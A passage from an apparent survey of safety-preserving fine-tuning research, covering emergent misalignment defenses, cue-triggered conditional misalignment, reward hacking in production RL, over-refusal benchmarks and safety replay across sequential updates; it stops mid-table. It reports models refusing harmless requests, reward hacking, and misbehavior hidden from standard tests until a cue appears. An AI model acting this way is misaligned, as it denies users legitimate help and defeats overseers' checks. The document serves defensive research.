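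Wang and colleagues also used bad advice to train a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Emergent misalignment therefore can't be only a loss of refusals, so refusals may not be the best training examples for preventing it.

### Five defenses during training

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) compares defenses that a company could apply to every customer's fine-tuning job. The goal was to prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the customer's task, even if that task was narrowly harmful. A defense that blocks the narrow behavior might also block legitimate tasks that differ from what the model already does.

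The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of 5,400 examples each, containing insecure code or subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. Two of the defenses keep the model close to the original on the customer's data by penalizing changes in its output probabilities (a KL penalty) or its internal states (LDIFS).

Two other methods induce the bad character temporarily during training, so that fine-tuning builds less of it into the weights. Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal state, and inoculation prompting adds an instruction to be evil and malicious. The trainer removes the added direction or instruction before deployment.

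The fifth defense, interleaving, is a form of replay. It mixes harmless requests with good answers from a public dataset, WildGuardMix, into the training data. In this case, it adds 270 examples, or 5% added data. Interleaving++ selects these examples instead of drawing them at random.

The table shows percentages averaged over the four datasets. The general questions are Betley's, and the last column uses new questions like those in the training data.

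| Defense | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Misaligned, like training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| No defense | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

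Interleaving++ reduced broad misalignment by an average of 94.3%, slightly less than persona-vector steering (96.6%). Models trained with Interleaving++ gave more coherent answers than the undefended model, but their answers were still far less coherent than before fine-tuning.

By design, Interleaving++ left the narrow bad behavior in place. After training on bad medical advice, the protected model still gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions (last column), the same share as without a defense. A company using Interleaving++ would still need another way to find and remove harmful task data.

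### Selecting examples by their loss gap

Interleaving++ looks for answers that an aligned model finds much more likely than misaligned models do. Kaczér and colleagues score each candidate example d as

$$s_d=\frac{\bar\ell_{\text{mis}}(d)-\ell_{\text{al}}(d)}{\ell_{\text{al}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

Here ℓ_al is the aligned model's average per-token loss on the answer, and ℓ̄_mis is the same loss averaged over several deliberately misaligned models. The small constant ε keeps short answers with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking. The misaligned models were trained on the three datasets other than the one under test, to simulate a customer whose data is new to the company.

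Suppose an answer has a loss of 0.5 under the aligned model and 1.0 under the misaligned models. Ignoring ε, its score is 1. An answer with losses of 2.0 and 2.5 has the same absolute gap but scores only 0.25. The score also tends to exclude bad answers, unlike selection by high loss alone. Misaligned models would usually assign those answers a higher probability than the aligned model does, which makes the score negative.

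Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Kaczér and colleagues noticed that training on these refusals made answers to general questions less coherent, so Interleaving++ drops any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start. Removing the refusals reduced the share of misaligned general answers from 2.3%, which was no better than with random examples, to 1.0%. These figures come from single runs, but they fit the evidence that emergent misalignment involves more than lost refusals.

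Adding more data also reduced misalignment. Interleaving++ left 9.6% of general answers misaligned with 1% added data, 0.5% with 20% and 0.2% with 50%. Results were weaker on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, where 5% added data reduced misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%. Random examples did almost as well, at 5.2%. Adding 50% selected data reduced misalignment to 0.3%. Across these two model sizes, there is no evidence that larger models need a smaller share of good data.

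### Effects on learning new tasks

Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic exercise with redefined operators to test whether the defenses interfere with harmless tasks. In one version, a plus sign means multiplication and a multiplication sign means addition. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30.0% accuracy and Interleaving++ reached 36.1%, but the model learned nothing with the KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, Interleaving++ scored 40.3%, close to the 41.6% from ordinary fine-tuning.

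The arithmetic result is compatible with Marek and colleagues' successful use of a KL penalty while teaching a model to write Verilog. They applied the penalty to replayed text, whereas Kaczér and colleagues applied theirs to the task data, where it directly opposes the new behavior.

A model could also still learn through reinforcement learning when interleaving was used. Reinforcement learning raised a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on grade-school math from 66.3% to 90.7% without any defense, and to 91.3% when batches of randomly chosen good examples made up 5% of the added training. With strong persona-vector steering, accuracy fell to 38.3%. The test covered only harmless math, so it doesn't show whether interleaving would prevent misalignment caused by reinforcement learning.

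### Rehearsing the model's description of itself

Another kind of good example is a passage in which the model describes itself. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked each misaligned model 100 times who it was. Most gave inconsistent answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer correctly. Tagade and colleagues take this as a sign that harmful training destabilizes the aligned character instead of installing a coherent bad one, and they suggest strengthening the original character.

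In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are harmless in themselves but can cause emergent misalignment. They mixed in self-reports at ratios from 1% to 33%. Their misalignment score averages results from a truthfulness test, Betley's questions, and two scenarios about disabling oversight and framing a colleague. Self-reports reduced this score more than general instruction data or inoculation prompting did, and combining self-reports with inoculation prompting reduced it further.

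The evidence for self-reports is narrower than the evidence for Interleaving++. Self-reports worked less well against insecure code, which had left GPT-4.1's usual description of itself mostly intact. At the highest ratio, self-reports made up a third of the data. With the combined defense, the model also learned fewer of the unpopular preferences it was supposed to, so part of the protection may come from weaker learning. Training the original GPT-4.1 on self-reports written by a misaligned model made it misaligned, so the trainer has to collect self-reports before the harmful training begins.

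### Re-alignment after harmful training

Good examples can also come after the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model on secure code after it had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 updates with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, due to a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. The realignment was about as fast as the one-shot repairs of refusal.

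Tagade and colleagues found that several kinds of data could reverse the damage from the unpopular preferences. With 2,000 examples of correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge, GPT-4.1's misalignment score fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. But not all harmless data works, since training a Qwen model to count words did nothing to reverse the misalignment caused by bad medical advice.

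Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a repair can be incomplete. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers propose that good data from a different domain mainly stops the bad behavior from spreading, while good data from the same domain does more to reverse the original training. If so, a model could pass a test of general questions and still misbehave in situations that resemble its harmful training.

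### Clean answers until the prompt contains a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this kind of failure in several experiments. In the first, they trained models on 6,000 recipes. Those for fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and the rest were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. After training, they asked the models each of Betley's eight questions in its usual form and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

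When 20% of its fine-tuning data was poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and matched the original model on a truthfulness test. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 was worse, giving misaligned answers to several of the usual questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

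This is conditional misalignment, with fish and the sea as the cues. The misbehavior they trigger is still broad, since nothing in the recipes taught the model how to make money or relieve boredom. However, the mixture contained no safe fish recipes, so the model never saw good examples in the same setting as the bad ones.

The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary chat requests answered by GPT-4.1. On the usual questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues then added a system prompt that told the model to write its answers as Python strings. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers under this prompt.

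| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| 90% | 25.0 | 43.3 |

Raising the share of good data from 10% to 80% made little difference for GPT-4o. The same was true of DeepSeek-V3.1, and when bad security advice replaced the code. With the security advice, asking for an explanation suitable for a complete beginner was enough to bring out the misalignment.

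### Why more good data may not remove it

Dubiński and colleagues think that harmful training changes both the model's general tendencies and its behavior in particular contexts, and that good data mainly corrects the general tendencies. A simplified loss shows how this could happen. Let b be the share of harmful code examples, p_code the probability that the model behaves badly in coding contexts, and p_chat the same probability in ordinary chat:

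$$L_{\text{mix}}=b\,\ell_{\text{bad}}(p_{\text{code}})+(1-b)\,\ell_{\text{good}}(p_{\text{chat}})$$

The first term is lowest when p_code is high, and the second is lowest when p_chat is low. More good chat data makes b smaller but doesn't lower p_code. In a real network, the same weights affect both probabilities, so chat data can still help somewhat in coding contexts.

This could also explain why two experiments on GPT-4o gave different results. When Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, mild misalignment appeared on general questions once 75% of the code was insecure. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with chat data, the model still appeared aligned at 90% insecure code. Chat data may seem to work better because it is easy to distinguish from code, so the model can confine its bad behavior to coding. This is a guess, because the two teams used different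 questions and graders, and Wang and colleagues did not test their mixtures with coding cues.

By the same reasoning, good data should help more when it covers the same setting as the harmful data. Secure answers to the same kinds of programming requests would add a term that favors a low p_code. Safe fish recipes would play the same role in the first experiment, but Dubiński and colleagues did not try them.

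### Good data afterward leaves less behind

In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training on good examples after the harmful ones worked better than mixing the two. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chat examples. After 10,000, almost none of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, which is about ten times the rate for the usual questions but far below the 22.3% from the mixture with 20% insecure code.

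The remaining problem is small. The 0.41% rate is about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, each answered 100 times in each of three training runs), all from two of the questions. The result still matters because similar misbehavior remained in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, even after DeepSeek was trained on about 43,000 good examples. Replacing the chat data with Alpaca requests did not remove the misbehavior either.

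Good data worked better after the harmful training than mixed into it, probably because harmful examples in a mixture keep reinforcing the bad behavior until training ends. The advantage doesn't come from using more good data per harmful example, since the mixture with 20% insecure code had four good examples for every harmful one, while the later training had fewer than two.

### A case from production training

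Dubiński and colleagues also describe a more realistic case from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). Models that learned to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in the grading of a task instead of doing it properly, became more broadly misaligned. Safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

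The good training in this case was feedback on the model's answers rather than a fixed set of safety examples, but it failed in much the same way as the chat data in the insecure-code experiment. The bad behavior survived in agent tasks, which the good training had not covered and where misbehavior can do more damage than a bad answer in chat.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, which reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. But Dubiński and colleagues found that certain prompts can still trigger misalignment after this training. When they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil, even a harmless system prompt about being truth-seeking could do so. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similarity in a model's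 internal states predicts which prompts will have this effect.

### Whether the successful defenses were tested with cues

The positive results above come mostly from standard questions, as the table shows.

| Work | Good training | Test of broad misalignment | Test with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Secure code or health advice, afterward | 44 general questions | None reported |
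| Kaczér and colleagues | General instructions, mixed in | Eight questions in three formats | None reported |
| Tagade and colleagues | Self-reports, mixed in | Eight questions, truthfulness and two agent scenarios | Only for self-reports combined with inoculation prompting |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Chat data, mixed in or afterward | Eight questions and truthfulness | Yes |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Chat safety training, afterward | Chat and agent tests | Agent tasks differed from the safety training |

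The 94.3% reduction from Interleaving++ therefore applies only to general questions. Kaczér and colleagues mixed general instructions with harmful data from one domain, much as Dubiński and colleagues did when they produced conditional misalignment. Their questions about the training domain don't show whether broader misalignment remains there, because they measured only the narrow behavior the model was supposed to learn. A better test would put the eight general questions in a medical or legal setting. Kaczér and colleagues also report only an average over the three question formats, which could hide a problem confined to one format.

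Tagade and colleagues tested their combined defense with different system prompts and found that it reduced conditional misalignment. But they chose prompts related to the inoculation prompt, such as one telling the model that it doesn't have to follow any rules. They did not report testing the defense with cues from the aesthetic preferences themselves, or testing self-reports alone with cues.

A company that offers fine-tuning has the customer's data, which helps it find cues even if it can't tell which examples are harmful. It could rewrite standard test questions using the subjects, templates and system prompts in that data. This would probably catch cues like fish or Python strings. It would be less reliable for inoculation prompts, since instructions with the opposite meaning sometimes triggered bad behavior too.

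Looking inside the model might also help detect misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was harmful, even though the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. They did not check whether cues would make those models misbehave, so it is not yet clear whether the feature can reveal conditional misalignment.

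## Over-refusal and the need for helpful examples

Replaying only refusals can cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. If every replayed prompt that contains the word "kill" ends in a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing whenever that word appears, and a task dataset of math problems or translations won't correct this. Adding harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, each with a helpful answer, reduces over-refusal considerably, but usually makes the model comply with a few more harmful requests.

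### What XSTest measures

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, 25 for each of ten types, such as words with two meanings or violence in video games. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts, made by changing the harmless questions as little as possible. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) becomes one about how to kill a person. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the word "kill".

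They read every response themselves and counted full and partial refusals. With its original system prompt, Llama-2-70B-Chat fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. It wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, even though it acknowledged that the question might be about a game. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% and partial ones to 16%. The model still never fully complied with a harmful question, which means much of the over-refusal had added no safety on this test.

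Röttger and colleagues attribute the problem to lexical overfitting, in which a model relies on individual words instead of the meaning of the whole request. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but Meta had not published the data, so they couldn't check. A replay set containing only refusals would recreate this imbalance.

XSTest has only short English questions, so a good score doesn't show that a model handles longer requests well. Some of the questions are contrived, such as one asking why white grapes shouldn't have kids. Automatic scoring can also be wrong. One simple method counted GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began by saying sorry for the loss.

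### Over-refusal rises with the amount of safety data

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and tested the resulting models on 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest. With 2,000 safety examples (r = 9.1%), LLaMA responded to more than half of the questions with exaggerated caution, although 500 to 1,000 examples had been enough to make it much less harmful. The researchers suspected that their training data contained too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

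Over-refusal did not show up on ordinary benchmarks. The model scored 77.1% on a reading-comprehension test with 2,000 safety examples and 77.2% without any, so a trainer who checks only general ability won't notice that the model has become overcautious.

Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal on XSTest rose as they added more safety examples, while the safety gains shrank. Even their largest sample, 1,000 examples, made up less than 5% of the training set, so a low mixing ratio doesn't rule out over-refusal.

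When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data in fine-tuning on grade-school math, a lower attack success rate (ASR) generally came with more refusals on XSTest for all three models. Adding more Aegis data didn't always lower ASR further, so going beyond a small initial amount risks more over-refusal for little or no gain in safety. DataRx chooses only refusals, so none of its examples show the model when to help.

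We can picture the model as refusing any request whose apparent danger exceeds a threshold. Adding refusals to the training data lowers that threshold, which reduces ASR but raises over-refusal. Adding helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous could instead improve the model's judgment of which requests are dangerous.

### How harmless wording becomes tied to refusal

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless wording, and a refusal in the training data applies to that wording too. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training requests and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally.

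They tested a version of Llama 3 modified to stop refusing. It refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When helpful answers received 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.4%. It refused only 45.4% of looser paraphrases, so the effect weakened as the wording differed more from the training data.

Xue and colleagues then paired 248 of the cleaned-up requests with helpful answers and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. In their main experiment, the model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of grade-school math problems. Bianchi and colleagues found no such widespread refusal with a similar amount of Alpaca data, so this comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of matched examples.

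Their reinforcement-learning experiment is more informative, because neither version refused any math problems. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate was 10% before training, 67% after training with Alpaca, and 18% with the matched examples. But the matched examples reduced the attack success rate on HEx-PHI slightly less, from 84.6% to 9.7%, compared with 0.3% for Alpaca.

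### Testing the helpful half separately

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) isolated the effect of helpful examples more cleanly. They collected disguised harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered safely on some attempts and unsafely on others. For each request, they used one of the model's safe responses as the training answer. They trained one model on the hardest half of these requests and another on a random half.

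They then repeated both runs with a harmless request after every harmful one. The added requests used the same role-play and hypothetical framing as jailbreaks, and the model also wrote the answers to them. The harmful examples and their order stayed the same. They trained a control model only on plain harmless requests.

The table gives results in percent. Separation is a simple measure of how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart, calculated as 100 minus ASR minus the refusal rate on harmless look-alikes.

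| Training data | ASR, disguised requests | Refusal, harmless look-alikes | Refusal, plain harmless | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 66.1 |
| Plain harmless requests | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 54.8 |
| Hard | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 14.1 |
| Random | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 18.3 |
| Hard, with look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 45.9 |
| Random, with look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 62.1 |

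Without look-alikes (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) in the training data, the model refused about a third of even plain harmless requests. The control shows that fine-tuning in general wasn't the main cause. Adding look-alikes greatly reduced over-refusal, but the improvement in attack success rate (ASR) shrank by three to five points.

No trained model separated harmful requests from harmless look-alikes better than the original did. The random set with look-alikes lowered ASR by 3.6 points and raised refusals of look-alikes by 7.6 points. If both kinds of request were equally common, that trade would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer were more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary refusal. Many developers would accept it on those terms, but it is less attractive in ordinary use, where harmless requests are probably much more common.

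In the mixed runs, choosing the hardest examples lowered the attack success rate from 7.9% to 5.1% but raised refusals of harmless look-alikes from 30% to 49%. DataRx also favors requests that the model handles badly, so anyone using it should check for over-refusal.

On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, look-alikes reduced over-refusal from at least 90% to between 52% and 72%, still far above the model's original rate. Gupta and colleagues trained models to be safer than before and did not teach them a new task. Replay that only preserves existing refusals might cause less over-refusal, but their experiment doesn't test this.

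### Explaining the problem instead of apologizing

The wording of the refusals matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safety responses into a stock refusal sentence and the reasons that follow it. They fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 Alpaca examples, varying only the form of the safety responses. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

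| Form of the safety response | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal sentence only | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80 | 4 | 5 |

A model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon after it was trained on refusal sentences followed by reasons. A version trained on reasons alone explained how to do it, but when asked about blowing up a house, it gave a warning and suggested getting professional help for problems with the home. The two versions answered nearly the same share of harmful requests across four jailbreak tests (21% and 20%, respectively).

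This fits the evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. If every safety response opens with the same apology, the model must either apologize or start helping before it has written anything about the request, and a suspicious word in the prompt may be enough to trigger a refusal. Giving a reason that names the requested act ties the response more closely to what the user asked.

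Kim and Kim started from base models, so their results may not carry over to replay. An aligned model often avoids giving harmful answers by opening with a refusal, and replaying explanations without one could make it less likely to do so. Vague "safe" answers can also backfire, as the ones in BeaverTails did. Replacing only some of the refusals with clear explanations, and testing for both harmful compliance and over-refusal, would be safer than replacing them all.

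### Keeping the replay set balanced

Half of the alignment data in *Unforgotten Safety* was harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but the buffer that Alssum and colleagues describe for Dark Experience Replay (DER) contains only refusals. DER refused up to 16.1% of harmless test requests, while Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which replays nothing, refused at most 3.0% of the same requests. Some of LwF's other results look unreliable, however. Alssum and colleagues did not report the natural comparison, a buffer with both halves of the alignment data.

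A trainer who uses look-alikes has to decide whether to replace some refusals with them or add them to the existing data. Suppose a training set has 9,000 task examples and 1,000 refusals. Replacing 500 refusals with look-alikes keeps r at 10% but leaves only 500 refusals. Adding 1,000 look-alikes keeps all the refusals and raises r to 18.2%.

If the loss is averaged over all tokens, helpful examples can have more influence than an equal number of refusals, because helpful answers are usually longer. Averaging the loss separately for each group avoids this.

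The original model can supply the helpful answers, as it did for Gupta and colleagues. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses the original model's answers, and adds ordinary task data to preserve the model's ability to locate objects in images. The harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones should include vocabulary from the new task. Xue and colleagues point out that "inject", "drop" and "execute" can sound dangerous elsewhere but are routine in database work, so a company fine-tuning a database assistant would want helpful examples with those words.

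### The cost in task accuracy

Plain mixing usually lowers task accuracy by no more than about two points. The clearest exception in Zhang and colleagues' tests was Mistral on grade-school math, which solved 54.4% of the problems without safety data and between 50.3% and 53.7% in the 14 runs with it. But all 14 runs are compared with a single run without safety data, so an unusually good result in that run would make every safety method appear to lower accuracy.

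Alssum and colleagues say that DER and A-GEM lower scores by less than two points on harmless data, but their results show losses of 2.8 and 2.2 points on math. The ordinarily fine-tuned model solved only 24.8% of the problems, so losing 2.8 points means solving about 11% fewer. With 500 test problems, a difference this size could be partly due to chance.

The larger losses mostly come from methods that do more than add examples. Refresh Learning, which makes the model partly unlearn each batch, lost 8.1 points on sentiment classification. LwF lost 13.2 points on math with Mistral and poisoned data. Entesari and Fazlyab's strict limit on safety failures reduced math performance by more than 36 points. These methods restrict or disturb what the model learns from the task, which tends to reduce performance more when the task is hard.

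Plain replay can occasionally hurt performance too. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, Mistral's score on pronoun resolution fell by nine points. Because results can vary widely between repeated runs, a trainer should compare several runs with and without safety data before deciding whether a loss is real.

### The cost in training time

The extra training time for plain mixing depends mainly on the number of tokens added. Suppose 9,000 task examples average 400 tokens each, including the prompt. Adding 1,000 refusals of 100 tokens each increases the total by 2.8%, and adding 1,000 helpful look-alikes of 400 tokens each increases it by another 11.1%. Balanced replay can therefore require several times as much extra computation as refusals alone, though the overall increase is still modest.

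Methods that compute a separate safety gradient at every step take longer to train with. SafeGrad, for example, took about 50% longer than plain mixing in the comparison of training schedules on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

Preparing the examples can take more computation than training on them. To find their hard requests, Gupta and colleagues generated 64 responses to each of 5,000 prompts, 320,000 in total, and had three models judge each response. Finding the helpful answers took about 12,000 responses, because they needed only one non-refusal per prompt.

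## Replay across repeated updates, personalization and reinforcement learning

Most replay experiments fine-tune a model once and then test it. Alssum and colleagues, for example, trained each model on a single customer task. A model in use may go through many updates, each starting from the previous one's weights, so small losses could add up. The longest published sequences of ordinary tasks with safety replay have only three to five rounds. In one experiment, 500 safety examples kept refusals in place through three rounds, but in another, the model's safety score fell by about eight points per round despite replay.

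### One safety set for three tasks

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to complete code, summarize German text and answer science questions, one task after another. They added the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples (r = 9.1%). Of these 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, with helpful answers.

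Without replay, both models became less safe in all six possible task orders. On average, Mistral's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%. The order made a large difference. Llama's ASR rose to only 10.4% after science questions when they came first, but averaged 47.7% after sequences that ended with them. ASR also rose when the task stayed the same, by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama after three rounds of code.

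The next table compares ordinary replay, Dark Experience Replay (DER) and a combination of the two. DER trains the model to match the original model's logits on the safety examples. The figures are percentages after the third task, averaged over three task orders. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless requests that models often mistake for harmful ones.

| Method | Mistral ASR | Mistral refusals, XSTest | Mistral refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Llama ASR | Llama refusals, XSTest | Llama refusals, OR-Bench-Hard |
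|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| DER | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Ordinary replay almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. DER changed both models least, so Mistral still gave most of its original unsafe answers and Llama still refused nearly three-quarters of OR-Bench-Hard. DER is therefore the better choice only if the original model's behavior is worth preserving.

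The loss weighting probably made over-refusal worse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the task loss and the replay loss separately within each batch, so a single safety example could count as much as all the task examples in its batch. This made the effective λ well above the 0.1 expected from the data proportions. With a more balanced safety set of 250 refusals and 250 helpful answers, Mistral's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, while ASR rose by 1 to 6 points.

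The order of the tasks hardly affected the combined method's final attack success rate, which stayed between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama across all six orders. Scores on the new tasks were about the same as without replay.

After each update, measuring how far the model's refusal direction (the direction in its internal activity that controls refusal) has moved would take less work than generating and judging hundreds of answers, but it doesn't work well as a safety check. In Mistral, the direction stayed almost where it was under DER (a cosine of 0.976 with the original) and turned much further under ordinary replay (0.718), yet ordinary replay gave a far lower ASR. In Llama, removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals after DER but only 6% after ordinary replay. Ordinary replay may have taught the model to refuse by some other internal route, though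 measuring at a different layer might give a different result.

### Losses that add up over five rounds

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in sequence, with 5,000 examples each. One comparison method, plain replay, mixed 10% safety data from BeaverTails into each subject's training set. The safety score is the average of the refusal rate on harmful requests, a truthfulness score and a social bias score.

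| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% BeaverTails | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Replay prevented 32% of the safety loss after the first round and 39% after the fifth, so repetition didn't make it less effective. It was too weak from the start, and the losses accumulated. BeaverTails is a poor source of replay data, and refusals give the model little practice at truthfulness or fairness, so better examples might have preserved safety for more rounds. The scores also look odd, because a starting score of 91.4 requires at least 74% on the truthfulness test even if the model refuses every harmful request and shows no bias, which is high for a small model from 2023. The trend is therefore more believable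 than the exact numbers.

SafeAnchor removes the part of each update that lies in directions important for safety, and penalizes drift from the previous round's model. After every round it also measures the refusal rate on 200 harmful requests, s_t, and compares this with the original model's rate, s₀. If

$$s_t < 0.95\,s_0$$

the model trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety and task data. In the three-subject version of the experiment, this happened only three times in 15 rounds and added 1.5 points to the final score. Most of the protection came from restricting the updates, so the experiment is weak evidence for occasional replay.

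Comparing each round with the original model is still a good idea. If each round removes 4% of the remaining refusals, a 5% limit relative to the previous round would never trigger, yet after ten rounds the model would refuse only 66% as often as it first did (0.96¹⁰). SafeAnchor's drift penalty has this weakness because it measures drift from the previous round, which may be one reason the model still lost about two points each time.

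### Renewing the safety set

Neither experiment enlarged or replaced the safety set between rounds, so it is hard to say how the set should change. Keeping it fixed is simple and avoids the errors that accumulate with generated replay. But with three passes per round, a model would see each example 30 times in ten rounds and might memorize the answers.

Adding to the safety set after every round creates a different problem, because r keeps rising. Suppose each round has 5,000 task examples, and the trainer starts with 500 safety examples and adds 100 after each of ten rounds. The set grows to 1,500, and r rises from 9.1% to 23%. Drawing 500 examples from the growing pool in each round would keep r constant. The new examples could match the latest task's format and vocabulary and include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The test requests should stay out of the pool.

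Filtering the task data is another option. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* trained models on four tasks in sequence without any safety examples, keeping only the 20% of task examples whose gradient sizes were closest to the median. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5's ASR was 10.2%, compared with 31.1% for a random 20% and 36.7% for all the data. Its truthfulness score was also about four points higher than with all the data. Selecting the examples added 51% to the computation. Nobody has yet reported combining this method with replay over several rounds.

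A trainer could instead repair the model whenever it becomes unsafe. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a previously aligned model realigns much faster than it aligned the first time, even when later training has weakened its visible safety behavior. But repairs may become less complete with repetition. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five cycles of harmful training and repair. The model tended to be less safe after each successive repair, and its general ability declined modestly. Harmful training is a harsher test than ordinary updates, so a model trained on harmless tasks might tolerate more cycles.

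### Training on private documents

Personalization often means teaching a model facts that only one person or company has. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its own internal documents to make an assistant (*On-Policy Distillation*, 2025). The company wanted the model to learn the documents and still follow instructions as well as before.

For replay, Thinking Machines Lab took prompts from a public chat dataset and had the original Qwen3-8B answer them. These answers preserved chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. Mixes with at least 30% chat data kept most of the model's ability to follow instructions, but no mix kept all of it. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its earlier behavior.

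| Training | Questions about the documents (%) | Following instructions (%) |
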